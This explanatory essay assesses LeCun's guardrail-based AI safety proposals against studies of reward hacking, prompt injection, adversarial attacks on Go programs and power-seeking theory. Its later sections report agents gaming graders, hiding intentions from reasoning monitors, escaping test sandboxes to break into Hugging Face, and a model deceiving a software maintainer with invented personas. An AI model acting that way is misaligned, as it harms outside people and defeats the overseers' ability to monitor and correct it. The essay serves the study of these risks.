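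Optimizing against scores that can be gamed seems to make models more inclined to game them. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found the highest rate of reward hacking, 13.9%, in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained with heavy reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* compares this with 0.6% for the sibling model DeepSeek-V3. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues tested this directly at Anthropic by training a large model in 80 environments they knew to be exploitable. In later simulations, the model stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. It had never done this before the training. It appeared well behaved when no score was at stake.

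An objective-driven planner would not need to acquire such a habit, because it minimizes a score in every episode and would search for the loopholes afresh each time.

### How well the remedies work

A limit on optimization avoids the worst losses, but only if designers know where to put it. In the illustrative table, stopping at 1,400 answers instead of 60,000 raises the true gain only from 1.16 to 1.25. Compared with a search equivalent to a billion answers, the same limit would more than double the true gain. Gao and colleagues tried a penalty on distance from the starting policy during reinforcement learning. The penalty worked like stopping early and did not improve the true score at any given distance. They note that this result may depend on their training settings.

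More labels help, but with steeply diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using four times as many labels helped substantially, but training four times on the same labels did not help. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold scorer and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the gain by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fits the results for the smallest proxy almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

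Their theory also suggests where to set the limit, because the divergence a proxy can support grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For best-of-n, twice as many comparisons therefore justify choosing among roughly twice as many answers.

Labels collected during optimization should be more useful, because they cover the unusual answers that optimization has made more common. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit but did not measure it. If developers split the same total distance into k rounds and train a new proxy before each, the final score rises by βd log k, with β taken from the reinforcement-learning curve. Going from four rounds to eight would then add as much as going from two to four. The calculation assumes that each new proxy is as good as the last.

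Designers can also compare several scorers, called an ensemble, as they can several world models. A pessimistic method uses the less favourable estimates. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which both ensembles and pessimistic methods reduced over-optimization, but they give no effect sizes. According to the title of one of those studies, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Aouad and colleagues also describe a proof that a policy trained on the plain estimate can fail where a pessimistic one succeeds, provided the labels cover enough of the relevant answers.

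For language models, the simplest remedy is to forbid cheating. In 2025 tests by the evaluation group METR, which Rogero reproduces, a model cheated in 80% of runs. Telling it "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%, and asking the model to use only the methods the designer intended raised the rate to 95%. More detailed bans have worked better. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. Listing the forbidden actions and threatening automatic failure cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under the stricter prompts, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test system.

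### Guardrails that only exclude

A defender of guardrails can answer that most of these failures involve scores that have to rank good outcomes. A guardrail's task is easier because it only has to mark some outcomes as bad, so errors in ranking safe routes wouldn't matter.

Several of the results support this. A rule that no car may stand on the ramp for more than a minute would have ruled out the traffic agents' trick, and a rule against driving the wrong way would have disrupted the boat's loop. Over-optimization is worst far from familiar data, so a guardrail that excluded unfamiliar states would prevent the steepest losses, but it would also exclude good new plans.

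But the rule about the ramp is obvious only in hindsight. An optimizer also tends to find another route when people block one, as Kouremetis saw with the shift to probing the test system. Rogero describes the same pattern in the Qwen team's training, where agents tried other commands when certain GitHub actions were blocked.

If the boundary is learned, it may be unreliable even before anyone optimizes against it. Pan and colleagues built detectors that compared an agent's actions with those of a trusted agent and only had to flag bad agents. They scored each detector by how often it rated a bad agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. The best score was 89%, but every detector they reported scored below 60% on at least one of five test cases. The detectors were simple and judged whole agents rather than single states, and each case had at most 23 agents,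 so a good guardrail classifier could do much better.

Pan and colleagues warn that a detector used in training would also have to withstand an agent optimizing against it. Steven Byrnes raises a similar worry about a learned score for kindness. Rogero cites an experiment in which developers used a monitor to look for signs of cheating in a language model's written reasoning. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the training score, models could learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning and keep cheating.

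## Tests of guardrails that act when the system acts

One way to keep a model from learning to game a safety check is to leave the check out of training and apply it each time the system is about to act. LeCun argued for this in Seoul on 12 October 2026, while discussing recent AI-related cyberattacks on Korean financial firms. According to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), he said that certain prompts can jailbreak today's language models and that it is hard to constrain them completely through fine-tuning alone. He expects objective-driven systems to evaluate safety constraints before acting. He conceded that this is hard to build but said engineering can solve the problem.

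LeCun blamed the attacks on firms that lacked security expertise and on holes in the sandboxes meant to confine the software. He did not see them as a sign that AI is becoming uncontrollable. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) also reports his view that better safeguards can contain such risks. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he said at the same event that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. These remarks are consistent if fine-tuning makes dangerous answers rarer without ruling them out.

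### What an input can and cannot change

LeCun is right that a prompt doesn't rewrite a fixed cost. A language model receives the developer's rules and the user's request as text and processes both with the same trained parameters. A cleverly worded request can therefore weaken the effect of the rules. A fixed guardrail cost is code. If someone tells the tea robot to forget its rule about people, the robot still adds the 20-point penalty for passing too close to a person, because that calculation doesn't use the instruction.

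But an input can change the plan without changing the rule. In the first tea example, the route across the rug had a task cost of 2 and a guardrail cost of 20, and the route behind the sofa had a task cost of 5. Suppose the owner insists that the tea must arrive hot, and the robot responds by multiplying the task cost by ten. The total cost is now 20 + 20 = 40 for the rug route and 50 for the sofa route, so the robot carries the tea past the toddler. Any factor above about 6.7 has this effect.

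Besides the task cost, an input can affect the perceived state, the world model's predictions, the configurator's weights and any learned classifier inside the guardrail. For example, the wording of a task could lead the configurator to lower a guardrail's weight. A rule such as "no toxic text" needs a trained network to recognize toxicity, and an input can mislead that network as it can any other.

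A hard constraint would remove the danger that comes from the task cost and the weights, but not the danger that comes from errors in perception, predictions or classifiers. These errors matter most for a system that works on a computer, because much of what it perceives is text written by strangers. Someone can hide instructions for an AI agent in a web page or an email, which security researchers call prompt injection.

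### A predictive check on language-model agents

Nobody has built the whole of LeCun's system, so nobody has tried to jailbreak it. The closest direct test is by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. They gave language-model agents a world model, which was itself a language model. It read the action an agent proposed and the safety rules, then described the likely consequences and judged the risk. They compared three arrangements:

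1. **No prediction.** The agent acts on its own judgment.
2. **Optional advice.** The agent may ask for a forecast and may ignore it.
3. **A gate.** The world model checks proposed actions before they take effect. If the gate blocks one, the agent must propose another, which goes through the same check.

The first test environment had office-style digital tasks with rules about permissions and private information. The agent received separate scores out of 100 for task completion and for safety adherence, which fell when the agent broke those rules.

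| Agent | Safety: no prediction | Safety: advice | Safety: gate | Completion: no prediction | Completion: advice | Completion: gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 | 73.40 | 85.10 | 83.63 | 84.42 | 82.41 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51 | 70.12 | 72.20 | 88.07 | 88.21 | 88.16 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 | 62.54 | 74.50 | 85.69 | 84.22 | 77.26 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51 | 75.12 | 78.29 | 89.81 | 83.31 | 85.15 |

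Despite the paper's title, the gate improved safety adherence for all four agents, by 2.7 to 10.1 points, while advice helped two and hurt the other two. This supports LeCun's preference for a check that the system can't skip. GPT-5.6-Terra had the usual tradeoff, with safety adherence rising from 72.51 to 78.29 and task completion falling from 89.81 to 85.15. None of the agents came near full adherence.

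The second environment was a set of simulated household tasks, which are closer to the tea robot's work. The gate raised the share of tasks that Gemini-3.7-Flash completed with confirmed safety from 20.38% to 32.98%. For the other three agents, the share fell by between 0.6 and 7.1 points. Small differences are weak evidence in this environment, because GPT-5.6-Terra's share fell from 27.50% to 22.00% when advice was optional, even though it never asked for a forecast. That drop must come from chance or a side effect of offering the tool, and either could also explain most of the changes under the gate.

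The gate raised average use in the digital tasks from about 135,000 tokens per task to 850,000, or 6.3 times as many, and roughly tripled it in the household tasks. Most of LeCun's planning would take place in abstract summaries instead of text, which should make each prediction take much less computation, but his planner would also have to predict the results of far more candidate actions.

### Weak forecasts and corrupted ones

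Zhao and colleagues then tested the forecasts separately, using recordings of agents at work. Seven models had to judge whether the current action, or a particular later one, would break a rule. Overall accuracy was a poor guide to safety, because if 5 actions in 100 are risky, a predictor that never warns is 95% accurate but misses every risky action. Several models recognized a much smaller share of the risky actions when judging later actions than when judging the current one.

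This result applies only partly to LeCun's planner. The predictors had to guess both what the agent would do next and what effects that would have, whereas a planner chooses the later actions itself and only has to predict their effects. The ability to recognize later risks also held up comparatively well in Qwen-AgentWorld, a language model built to simulate the environments agents work in. That is mildly encouraging for an approach that trains world models specifically to predict.

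In a third experiment, Zhao and colleagues tampered with the information that the gated Qwen agent received in the digital tasks.

| What the agent received | Safety adherence | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction, no gate | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated text instead of an explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Forecast with the risk reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of trying the action in a separate copy of the environment | 84.7 | 78.3 |

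Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents don't faithfully use the content of forecasts, because safety gains survive even when the forecast is nonsense. But in four of their five kinds of tampering, including the unrelated text, the gate still had the original risk judgment and kept blocking actions rated as risky. The agent lost only the explanation of what was wrong. The safety gain could therefore come from the blocking, and the explanation may mainly have helped the agent find an acceptable way to finish its task.

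When the risk was reversed, the gate blocked actions it should have allowed and allowed ones it should have blocked. Safety adherence was higher than in any other row, apparently because an agent that completes almost nothing has few chances to break a rule. A guardrail's safety score therefore means little without the completion score.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to LeCun's proposal. Trying an action in a copy of the environment shows its immediate effect without prediction error, yet safety adherence was no better than with ordinary forecasts. Better one-step predictions would therefore not have removed the remaining violations. Each check covered only one action, and later actions could still break a rule. LeCun's guardrails score every state in a plan, which should catch more of these cases if the plan extends far enough ahead and the rules cover the harm.

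His design also avoids one of the failures in the study. Some agents treated a forecast of zero risk as confirmation and went ahead without looking further. In a simulated kitchen, an agent tried a precaution the world model suggested, found it impossible, and went back to pouring the water anyway. A Mode-2 planner has no separate agent that can disregard a forecast, because the predicted cost determines which plan it selects.

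### Three guardrails with better results

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) had reported much larger gains from a similar gate earlier in the year. The paper addresses harm that appears late. In one example, an agent changes a computer's built-in version of the Python programming language to get a project running, which later breaks other software that depends on the old version. SafePred uses a language model to predict both the next screen and the action's longer-term effect on the task, and to list any safety policies the action would violate. A fixed rule turns the list into a risk score. If the score is too high, the agent gets an explanation and revises its action and its overall plan.

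Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on a GPT-4o agent. The share of tasks in which the agent complied with the policies rose from 87.0% to 99.0% on OS-Harm, a set of computer tasks, and from 54.8% to 97.6% on WASP, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks. The agent's success rate also rose, from 22.0% to 35.0% on OS-Harm and from 63.1% to 97.6% on WASP, so a guardrail that explains what is wrong doesn't have to reduce performance.

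The evidence on delayed harm is weaker. In the OS-Harm tasks designed to test it, the agent already complied 93.2% of the time without a guardrail, so there was little room for improvement. With only a general safety instruction in the prompt, the agent complied 95.0% of the time across OS-Harm as a whole. Results also varied by predictor. Of the six models that Chen and colleagues tried as the predictor, two raised overall compliance to 98% or 99%, and the other four only to between 92% and 94%.

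*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the guardrail that most resembles LeCun's design internally. A small recurrent network compresses everything the agent has done into a fixed-size state and predicts the next state that the proposed action would lead to, rather than writing a forecast in words. Two trained networks then score that predicted state, one for immediate danger and the other for danger that has built up over several steps. A call takes 25 milliseconds on average, compared with seven seconds or more for SafePred in the same tests.

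Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard on one benchmark, SafetyDrift, and used the same thresholds on three others. They also tested SafePred on all four. The table shows the share of unsafe runs in which each guardrail raised an alarm, and the share of safe runs in which it raised a false alarm.

| Benchmark | DreamGuard: unsafe runs caught | DreamGuard: false alarms | SafePred: unsafe runs caught | SafePred: false alarms |
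|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 37.0% | 44.4% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 33.5% | 5.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 37.5% | 1.2% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 14.7% | 30.8% |

SafePred's near-perfect compliance in its own tests did not carry over to these. The set-up may explain part of the gap, since here SafePred only had to detect unsafe runs and could not help an agent revise its plan. DreamGuard also did worse outside its training benchmark. Its designers had set its thresholds to limit false alarms, but on AgentDojo it flagged nearly 30% of safe runs as unsafe. When it guarded a live agent running on GPT-5.1, it achieved a safety rate of 72.92% and preserved 90.38% of the agent's usefulness. That was the best balance of safety and usefulness among the guardrails Lin and colleagues compared, but it falls far short of guaranteeing safety.

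The third system, ReGuard, adapts an idea from control engineering. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, argue that refusing to act is sometimes dangerous, for example when a car is heading for an obstacle. They applied the idea behind safety filters for robots to text, training a small language model in simulators to estimate how close the system would come to failure if it did its best from then on. If the model estimates that a proposed action would bring the system too close to failure, ReGuard replaces the action with a safer one.

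In a simulated driving task where the model steered using only a written description of the road, ReGuard reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no special training, reached it in 39.5% and failed in 59.4%. Even a controller that could read the car's true position failed in 13.2%. ReGuard's main weakness was overconfidence. It flagged only 56% of the actions from which it then failed to recover. In a shopping task, it kept the total within budget for seven of eight carts, the same as GPT-4o without training for the task.

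Pandya and colleagues also tested a guardrail that could only give advice. A language model played a human driver, and ReGuard wrote it warnings based on the correct manoeuvre, which came from the controller that knew the car's position. The driver's failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. For a driver that responded only to urgent advice, the rate fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. When a system acts through people, as a chatbot does, even a correct safety judgment may not prevent harm.

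Pandya and colleagues note that they need simulators with reliable safety signals, which many tasks lack, and that each guardrail serves one fixed definition of safety. All three systems guard language models, not a planner like LeCun's. The results show that checks before acting can help, sometimes a great deal, but not how well guardrails would work when the planner searches for plans that score well on them.

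### A Go program with a perfect world model

WASP's attacks predate SafePred, so they could not have been tailored to it. A determined attacker would study the guardrail and look for its mistakes. The best-known experiments of that kind concern KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human.

KataGo resembles an objective-driven planner. It searches through possible moves, and a trained network estimates who is likely to win from each position, much as LeCun's critic estimates later costs. Its task is easier than a household robot's in two ways. Its world model contains no errors, because the rules of Go determine exactly which position each move leads to. Its objective, winning under those rules, is also exact, and an opponent can't alter it.

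Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to defeat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well in general. It led KataGo into positions that KataGo's trained network evaluated incorrectly, and KataGo then made serious blunders. The same attack worked against other superhuman Go programs, and skilled human players learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

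The opponent used only legal moves and did not change KataGo's objective. KataGo kept choosing the moves that it estimated were best for winning. A tea robot with an unchanged guardrail could fail in the same way if an unusual scene led its critic or its perception to misjudge the danger.

KataGo's developers responded by training it on examples of the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three broader defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*: training on positions that people had constructed to show the weakness, repeated rounds of training attacker and defender against each other, and a different type of neural network. Some protected KataGo against known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the old one.

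This evidence applies more to the learned parts of LeCun's design than to its fixed rules. KataGo has no hard constraint that excludes dangerous positions, and nobody could write one, because recognizing them is the difficult part of Go. A limit on a robot arm's force needs no such judgment. Wang, Gleave and colleagues also trained their attacker using KataGo's own network, and an outsider might not have that access to a company's private system. But the attack also worked against other programs, which suggests that secrecy gives only limited protection. The Go results are strong evidence that search with a fixed objective does not make a system immune to hostile inputs when its guardrails depend on a trained estimate.

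### A predictor with no goals of its own

Bengio has proposed a different way to check actions before a system takes them. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit research organization in Montreal, to develop what he calls Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the system as non-agentic, meaning that it would not pursue goals in the world. It would form theories to explain its data, then use them to answer questions with probabilities. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action leads to harm, and block the action if the probability exceeded a limit.

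Uncertainty is central to the plan. Suppose the predictor assigns a 90% probability to the toddler being asleep. Carrying tea across the rug has a 0.1% chance of causing a burn if the toddler is asleep and a 30% chance if the toddler is awake. A predictor that used only the likelier theory would estimate the risk at 0.1%. Weighting both theories by their probability gives 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 3.1%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit would stop the robot.

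Bengio and LeCun both want a system that predicts an action's consequences before the action is taken. Unlike LeCun, Bengio would not use the predictor to search for a plan, so it would have no task that a false prediction could advance. This removes an incentive for deception, but the predictor could still make mistakes. An agent that kept proposing variations of a plan until one passed would still be searching for those mistakes, much as the Go attacker searched for KataGo's. The predictor would also need a definition of harm, which is as hard to write for Bengio's guardrail as for LeCun's.

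The 2025 paper is a research plan and reports no working Scientist AI. Among systems testable in 2026, the predictors in Zhao and colleagues' study had a similar role. They were ordinary language models without the careful treatment of uncertainty that Bengio wants, so the risks they missed are a reason to test his proposal rather than evidence that it would fail.

### Immune or more resistant

A narrow kind of guardrail could be called "immune" to user prompts. If a hard constraint limits a robot arm's energy, and the robot computes that energy from its own joint sensors, no prompt can make the arm exceed the limit. An attacker would have to tamper with the sensors or the code. Training gives language models no equivalent protection, although developers can put similar limits on the tools those models control.

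Guardrails against deception, toxic text or harm to a person's health need trained components to detect what they forbid. LeCun's argument shows at most that these guardrails make a system "more resistant" to attack, not immune, and the difference matters because attackers can try again. If a guardrail misses one hostile input in a hundred and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one through. Cutting the miss rate to one in a thousand lowers that chance to about 10%, but 1,000 attempts bring it back to 63%.

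Designers can make repeated attempts harder by limiting their number or by handing control to a person after several blocked plans. Even then, only a direct comparison could show that an objective-driven system resists attack better than a language model behind the kind of gate Zhao and colleagues tested. Both systems would have to do the same tasks, and the attackers would need time to study each one.

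## Whether AI seeks control without a drive to dominate

In the experiments with Go programs and hostile prompts, the threat to a guardrail came from outside the system. Many researchers worry more about a system that tries to gain control over people, because a guardrail would then have to withstand the system's own planner. LeCun thinks this fear confuses intelligence with the wish to dominate.

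### The argument from evolution

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the 2019 Scientific American essay that prompted the Facebook debate with Russell and Bengio, LeCun and Zador argue that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal, so the goal has to come from somewhere else. In animals it comes from natural selection, which hardwired survival and reproduction as instincts. Our ancestors were often violent primates, and intelligence helped them gain rank and have offspring, so people easily assume that intelligence and dominance go together. AI systems never went through natural selection and "did not need to evolve a survival instinct", so in the essay's view their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

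Zador and LeCun use other intelligent animals to argue that dominance-seeking goes with testosterone more than with intelligence. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, and orangutans live mostly alone. In both species, the males fight over access to females. Zador and LeCun add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

The essay's animal examples show that intelligence can exist without an interest in rank. They are weaker evidence of what an intelligent creature does when something blocks its goal. According to the essay, male elephants fight because only the strongest can mate, so even in this example, dominance is a means to mating.

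Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, rejects the premise about natural selection. According to *The Selfish Machine*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, he argues that competition between companies and between militaries already subjects AI systems to natural selection, which will make them selfish and driven to dominate. Competition does affect which systems survive, but developers and customers choose among them, and a company has good reason to drop a model that disobeys. This selection could therefore also favour obedience, or at least the appearance of it.

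### Control as a means

Another reply does not depend on evolution. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a robot built only to play chess. Without special precautions, he argued, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, because all of this would help it play more and better chess. Omohundro called these tendencies drives. The planner arrives at them by working out what would help it meet its objective, whereas designers write the drives in LeCun's intrinsic cost directly into the objective.

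Instrumental convergence is the thesis that many different goals give an agent reason to pursue the same means. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where his examples of such means include staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent and gaining resources. Russell's coffee robot is a small-scale example.

Bostrom also argued in that paper that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. Zador and LeCun start from a very similar premise, so the two sides agree that intelligence brings no particular goal with it. They disagree about what a capable machine will do once someone has given it a goal, which Zador and LeCun don't discuss in their 2019 essay.

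### What Turner and his colleagues proved

Alexander Turner and four colleagues formalized part of the thesis in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They used a Markov decision process, the kind of model Russell used for the coffee robot, to study what is optimal for most of the objectives an agent could have.

Suppose a robot can make these moves:

- start → off
- start → doorway
- doorway → kitchen, or doorway → hall

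Once it is off, in the kitchen or in the hall, it stays there for good. Its objective gives these three end states the costs 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and only the end state counts. There are six possible orders:

| Cost of off | Cost of kitchen | Cost of hall | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Off |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Off |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Doorway |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Doorway |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Doorway |
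| 3 | 2 | 1 | Doorway |

The robot avoids shutdown under four of the six objectives, although none of them includes survival. The doorway leads to two end states and the off switch to only one, so the best end state is more often beyond the doorway. With 99 rooms instead of two, shutdown would be best for only one objective in a hundred.

Turner and his colleagues measure the power of a state by how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many objectives. In the example, the lowest cost the robot can reach averages 1.33 across the six rows if it is in the doorway and 2 if it is off, so it has more power in the doorway by this measure.

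The general result is that if the futures open after one choice include a copy of those open after another, the wider choice is optimal for most objectives. "Most" means that if you take any objective and shuffle its values among the states in every possible way, the wider choice is at least as good as the other under at least half of the resulting objectives. A related result is that an agent that cares about its long-run average reward tends to head for the larger set of final states. Environments in which someone can shut the agent down often have the structure these results require, because being off leaves only one future.

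The proofs assume that the agent acts optimally in a finite world that it observes fully and knows exactly, and that its reward depends on the state it is in. Power here means having options, which needn't involve power over anyone. For example, a robot can keep both the kitchen and the hall available without threatening anybody. The result becomes worrying when an agent keeps its options open by taking options away from people.

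### Objections to the theorem

Designers choose objectives deliberately, and their choices may favour staying on even more strongly than random ones do, because people usually give machines tasks that require them to be running. The first two rows of the table, from which LeCun could say a competent engineer would choose, contain objectives that make the robot switch itself off immediately, so it never delivers any tea. An engineer would have to penalize interference with the switch while leaving the robot a reason to work, which is what Nayebi's ordered terms are for.

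Turner raised another difficulty in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). Training a network with a reward doesn't necessarily produce an agent that pursues the reward, so a theorem about optimal agents may not describe trained ones. This matters a great deal for language models but less for LeCun's planner, which explicitly searches for the plan with the lowest cost, although a real search finds only approximately the best plan. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli also extended the theory in 2022 to many non-optimal decision-makers, provided changing their settings can redirect them towards different outcomes. LeCun wants users to be able to redirect his planner this way.

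The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested Bostrom's list in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), again for an agent with randomly chosen desires. He found that rational choice favours actions that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's present desires or leave more choices for later. He found no such bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the biases he did find at best weakly support the prediction of catastrophe.

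An agent can be biased towards seizing control and still be unlikely to do it. Suppose an agent has 100 possible actions. One is to seize control of a company's computers, which would let it choose among ten final outcomes, while the other 99 lead to one outcome each. If each of the 109 outcomes is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the probability that seizing control is its best action is 10 in 109, or about 9%. That is ten times the probability for any other single action, but the agent will probably do something else. If control allowed 1,000 outcomes instead of ten, the probability would be 91%. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how much more an agent could do with control than without it, and neither the theorem nor Gallow's analysis includes an estimate of this for the real world.

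### Short tasks and long ones

LeCun said in 2019 that a robot sent to fetch coffee has no more reason to protect itself once the coffee arrives. A calculation shows when this helps. Suppose a robot has a 1 in 100,000 chance each minute of being switched off by someone, and would need ten minutes to disable the switch.

| Length of task | Chance of finishing if the robot starts at once | Chance if it disables the switch first |
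|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 99.998% | 99.990% |
| 1 hour | 99.94% | 99.99% |
| 1 week | 90.4% | 99.99% |

Disabling the switch takes longer than the two-minute delivery, so it makes failure more likely. For an hour's work, it raises the chance of success by 0.05 percentage points, so a very small guardrail cost for tampering would outweigh the benefit. For a week's work, it raises the chance by almost ten points, and the guardrail cost has to be nearly 200 times as large.

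A short planning horizon gives similar protection. V-JEPA 2-AC planned only one action ahead when moving a robot arm, so it could not have chosen an action for a benefit an hour later. But LeCun's proposed critic and hierarchical planning would extend the horizon, so this protection shrinks as the machine becomes more useful.

Even a bounded task is unfinished until the system has completed it and confirmed that it has. If the task is very hard, or the system can't determine whether its answer will be accepted, it still has a reason to seek more access and help. Real agents did this in 2026.

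### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. Its test, ExploitGym, required an agent to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they departed from this setup.

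The agents used a shared storage service to leave one another messages and to reach the internet. Agents that were stuck began looking for answers on other companies' systems. Between 10 and 12 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained credentials for its messaging platform and some private data. Some agents copied private test data into a public data set. Others went back to OpenAI's own network and took full control of a research cluster. Staff found the activity after a security alert on 19 July. OpenAI says that customer data and its products were unaffected.

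The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Most of the agents had already found the correct string by cheating. They kept attacking because they believed the grader would also check how they had obtained the string. The grader didn't check this, so continuing the break-in could not have improved their scores.

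Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agents wanted to rule anyone. OpenAI attributes the incident to patterns of cheating, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorized communication and the adoption of other agents' goals. It reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. Others refused to take part. One wrote that the board showed "clearly infrastructure hacking" and that it should not join in.

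### Claude Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was running a similar test that month. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models had to solve hacking challenges, such as finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. Staff had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

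In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project, then invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the problem and found no evidence of real-world harm, but it noted that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

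AISI writes that nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone and that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task. The agent had no instruction against deception either. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because the same behaviour occurred in runs with correct instructions.

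Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated characters, so it might have been mistaken about whether they were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this with simulated tools that could not reach anyone. They took the model's running summary of its work from the point where it was about to submit the code, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

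With about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not said, when asked, that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. When left to continue, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. After the team added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that an attack would harm real people.

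Järviniemi and colleagues also looked for clearly invalid reasoning about whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers use such assistants. Every invalid argument they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, a pattern they call motivated reasoning.

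### Two readings of the incidents

In an interview with Fortune on 1 October 2026, LeCun said that the agents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that their sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed" (Constantin, 2026, *'I think he's completely deluded'*). He called the incidents "totally preventable" and said he had "zero concerns" about them.

Much of the evidence supports him on prevention. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signals. One team had seen unauthorized messages and internet access in late May. OpenAI had left its monitoring of the models' written reasoning off for these tests, and estimates that the monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. In a later test, the instructions and software around the public version of ChatGPT reduced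 the tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. AISI's case did not involve a leak, since staff had opened the connection themselves. The programmer Simon Willison was most surprised that AISI had run such agents without any network sandboxing.

LeCun's other claim is only partly right. The agents were trying to find a string, as they had been asked to, but they hadn't been asked to break into Hugging Face. One of them wrote in its reasoning that the user had asked for an attack on the test software, "not external HF". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the AISI incident, and three earlier break-ins by Claude models during tests, to a failure of operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task".

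That last phrase is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. The thesis doesn't require a wish to dominate, so the absence of one doesn't count against it. If the agents were only doing what they had been asked to do, as LeCun says, then an ordinary task was enough to produce a break-in. His explanation therefore fits the thesis he rejects. The remaining dispute is whether engineers can keep building sandboxes that contain the agents as they improve. OpenAI had tested this sandbox, and the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws.

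The incidents are also relevant to LeCun's plan for making AI safe gradually. Fortune's *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers preposterous* (2023) reports that he is confident people are "not stupid enough" to give great power to systems they haven't tested thoroughly in sandboxes. OpenAI's research model had not been released, and the damage happened during testing. However, both organizations noticed, stopped the tests and changed their methods, as LeCun expects engineers to do.

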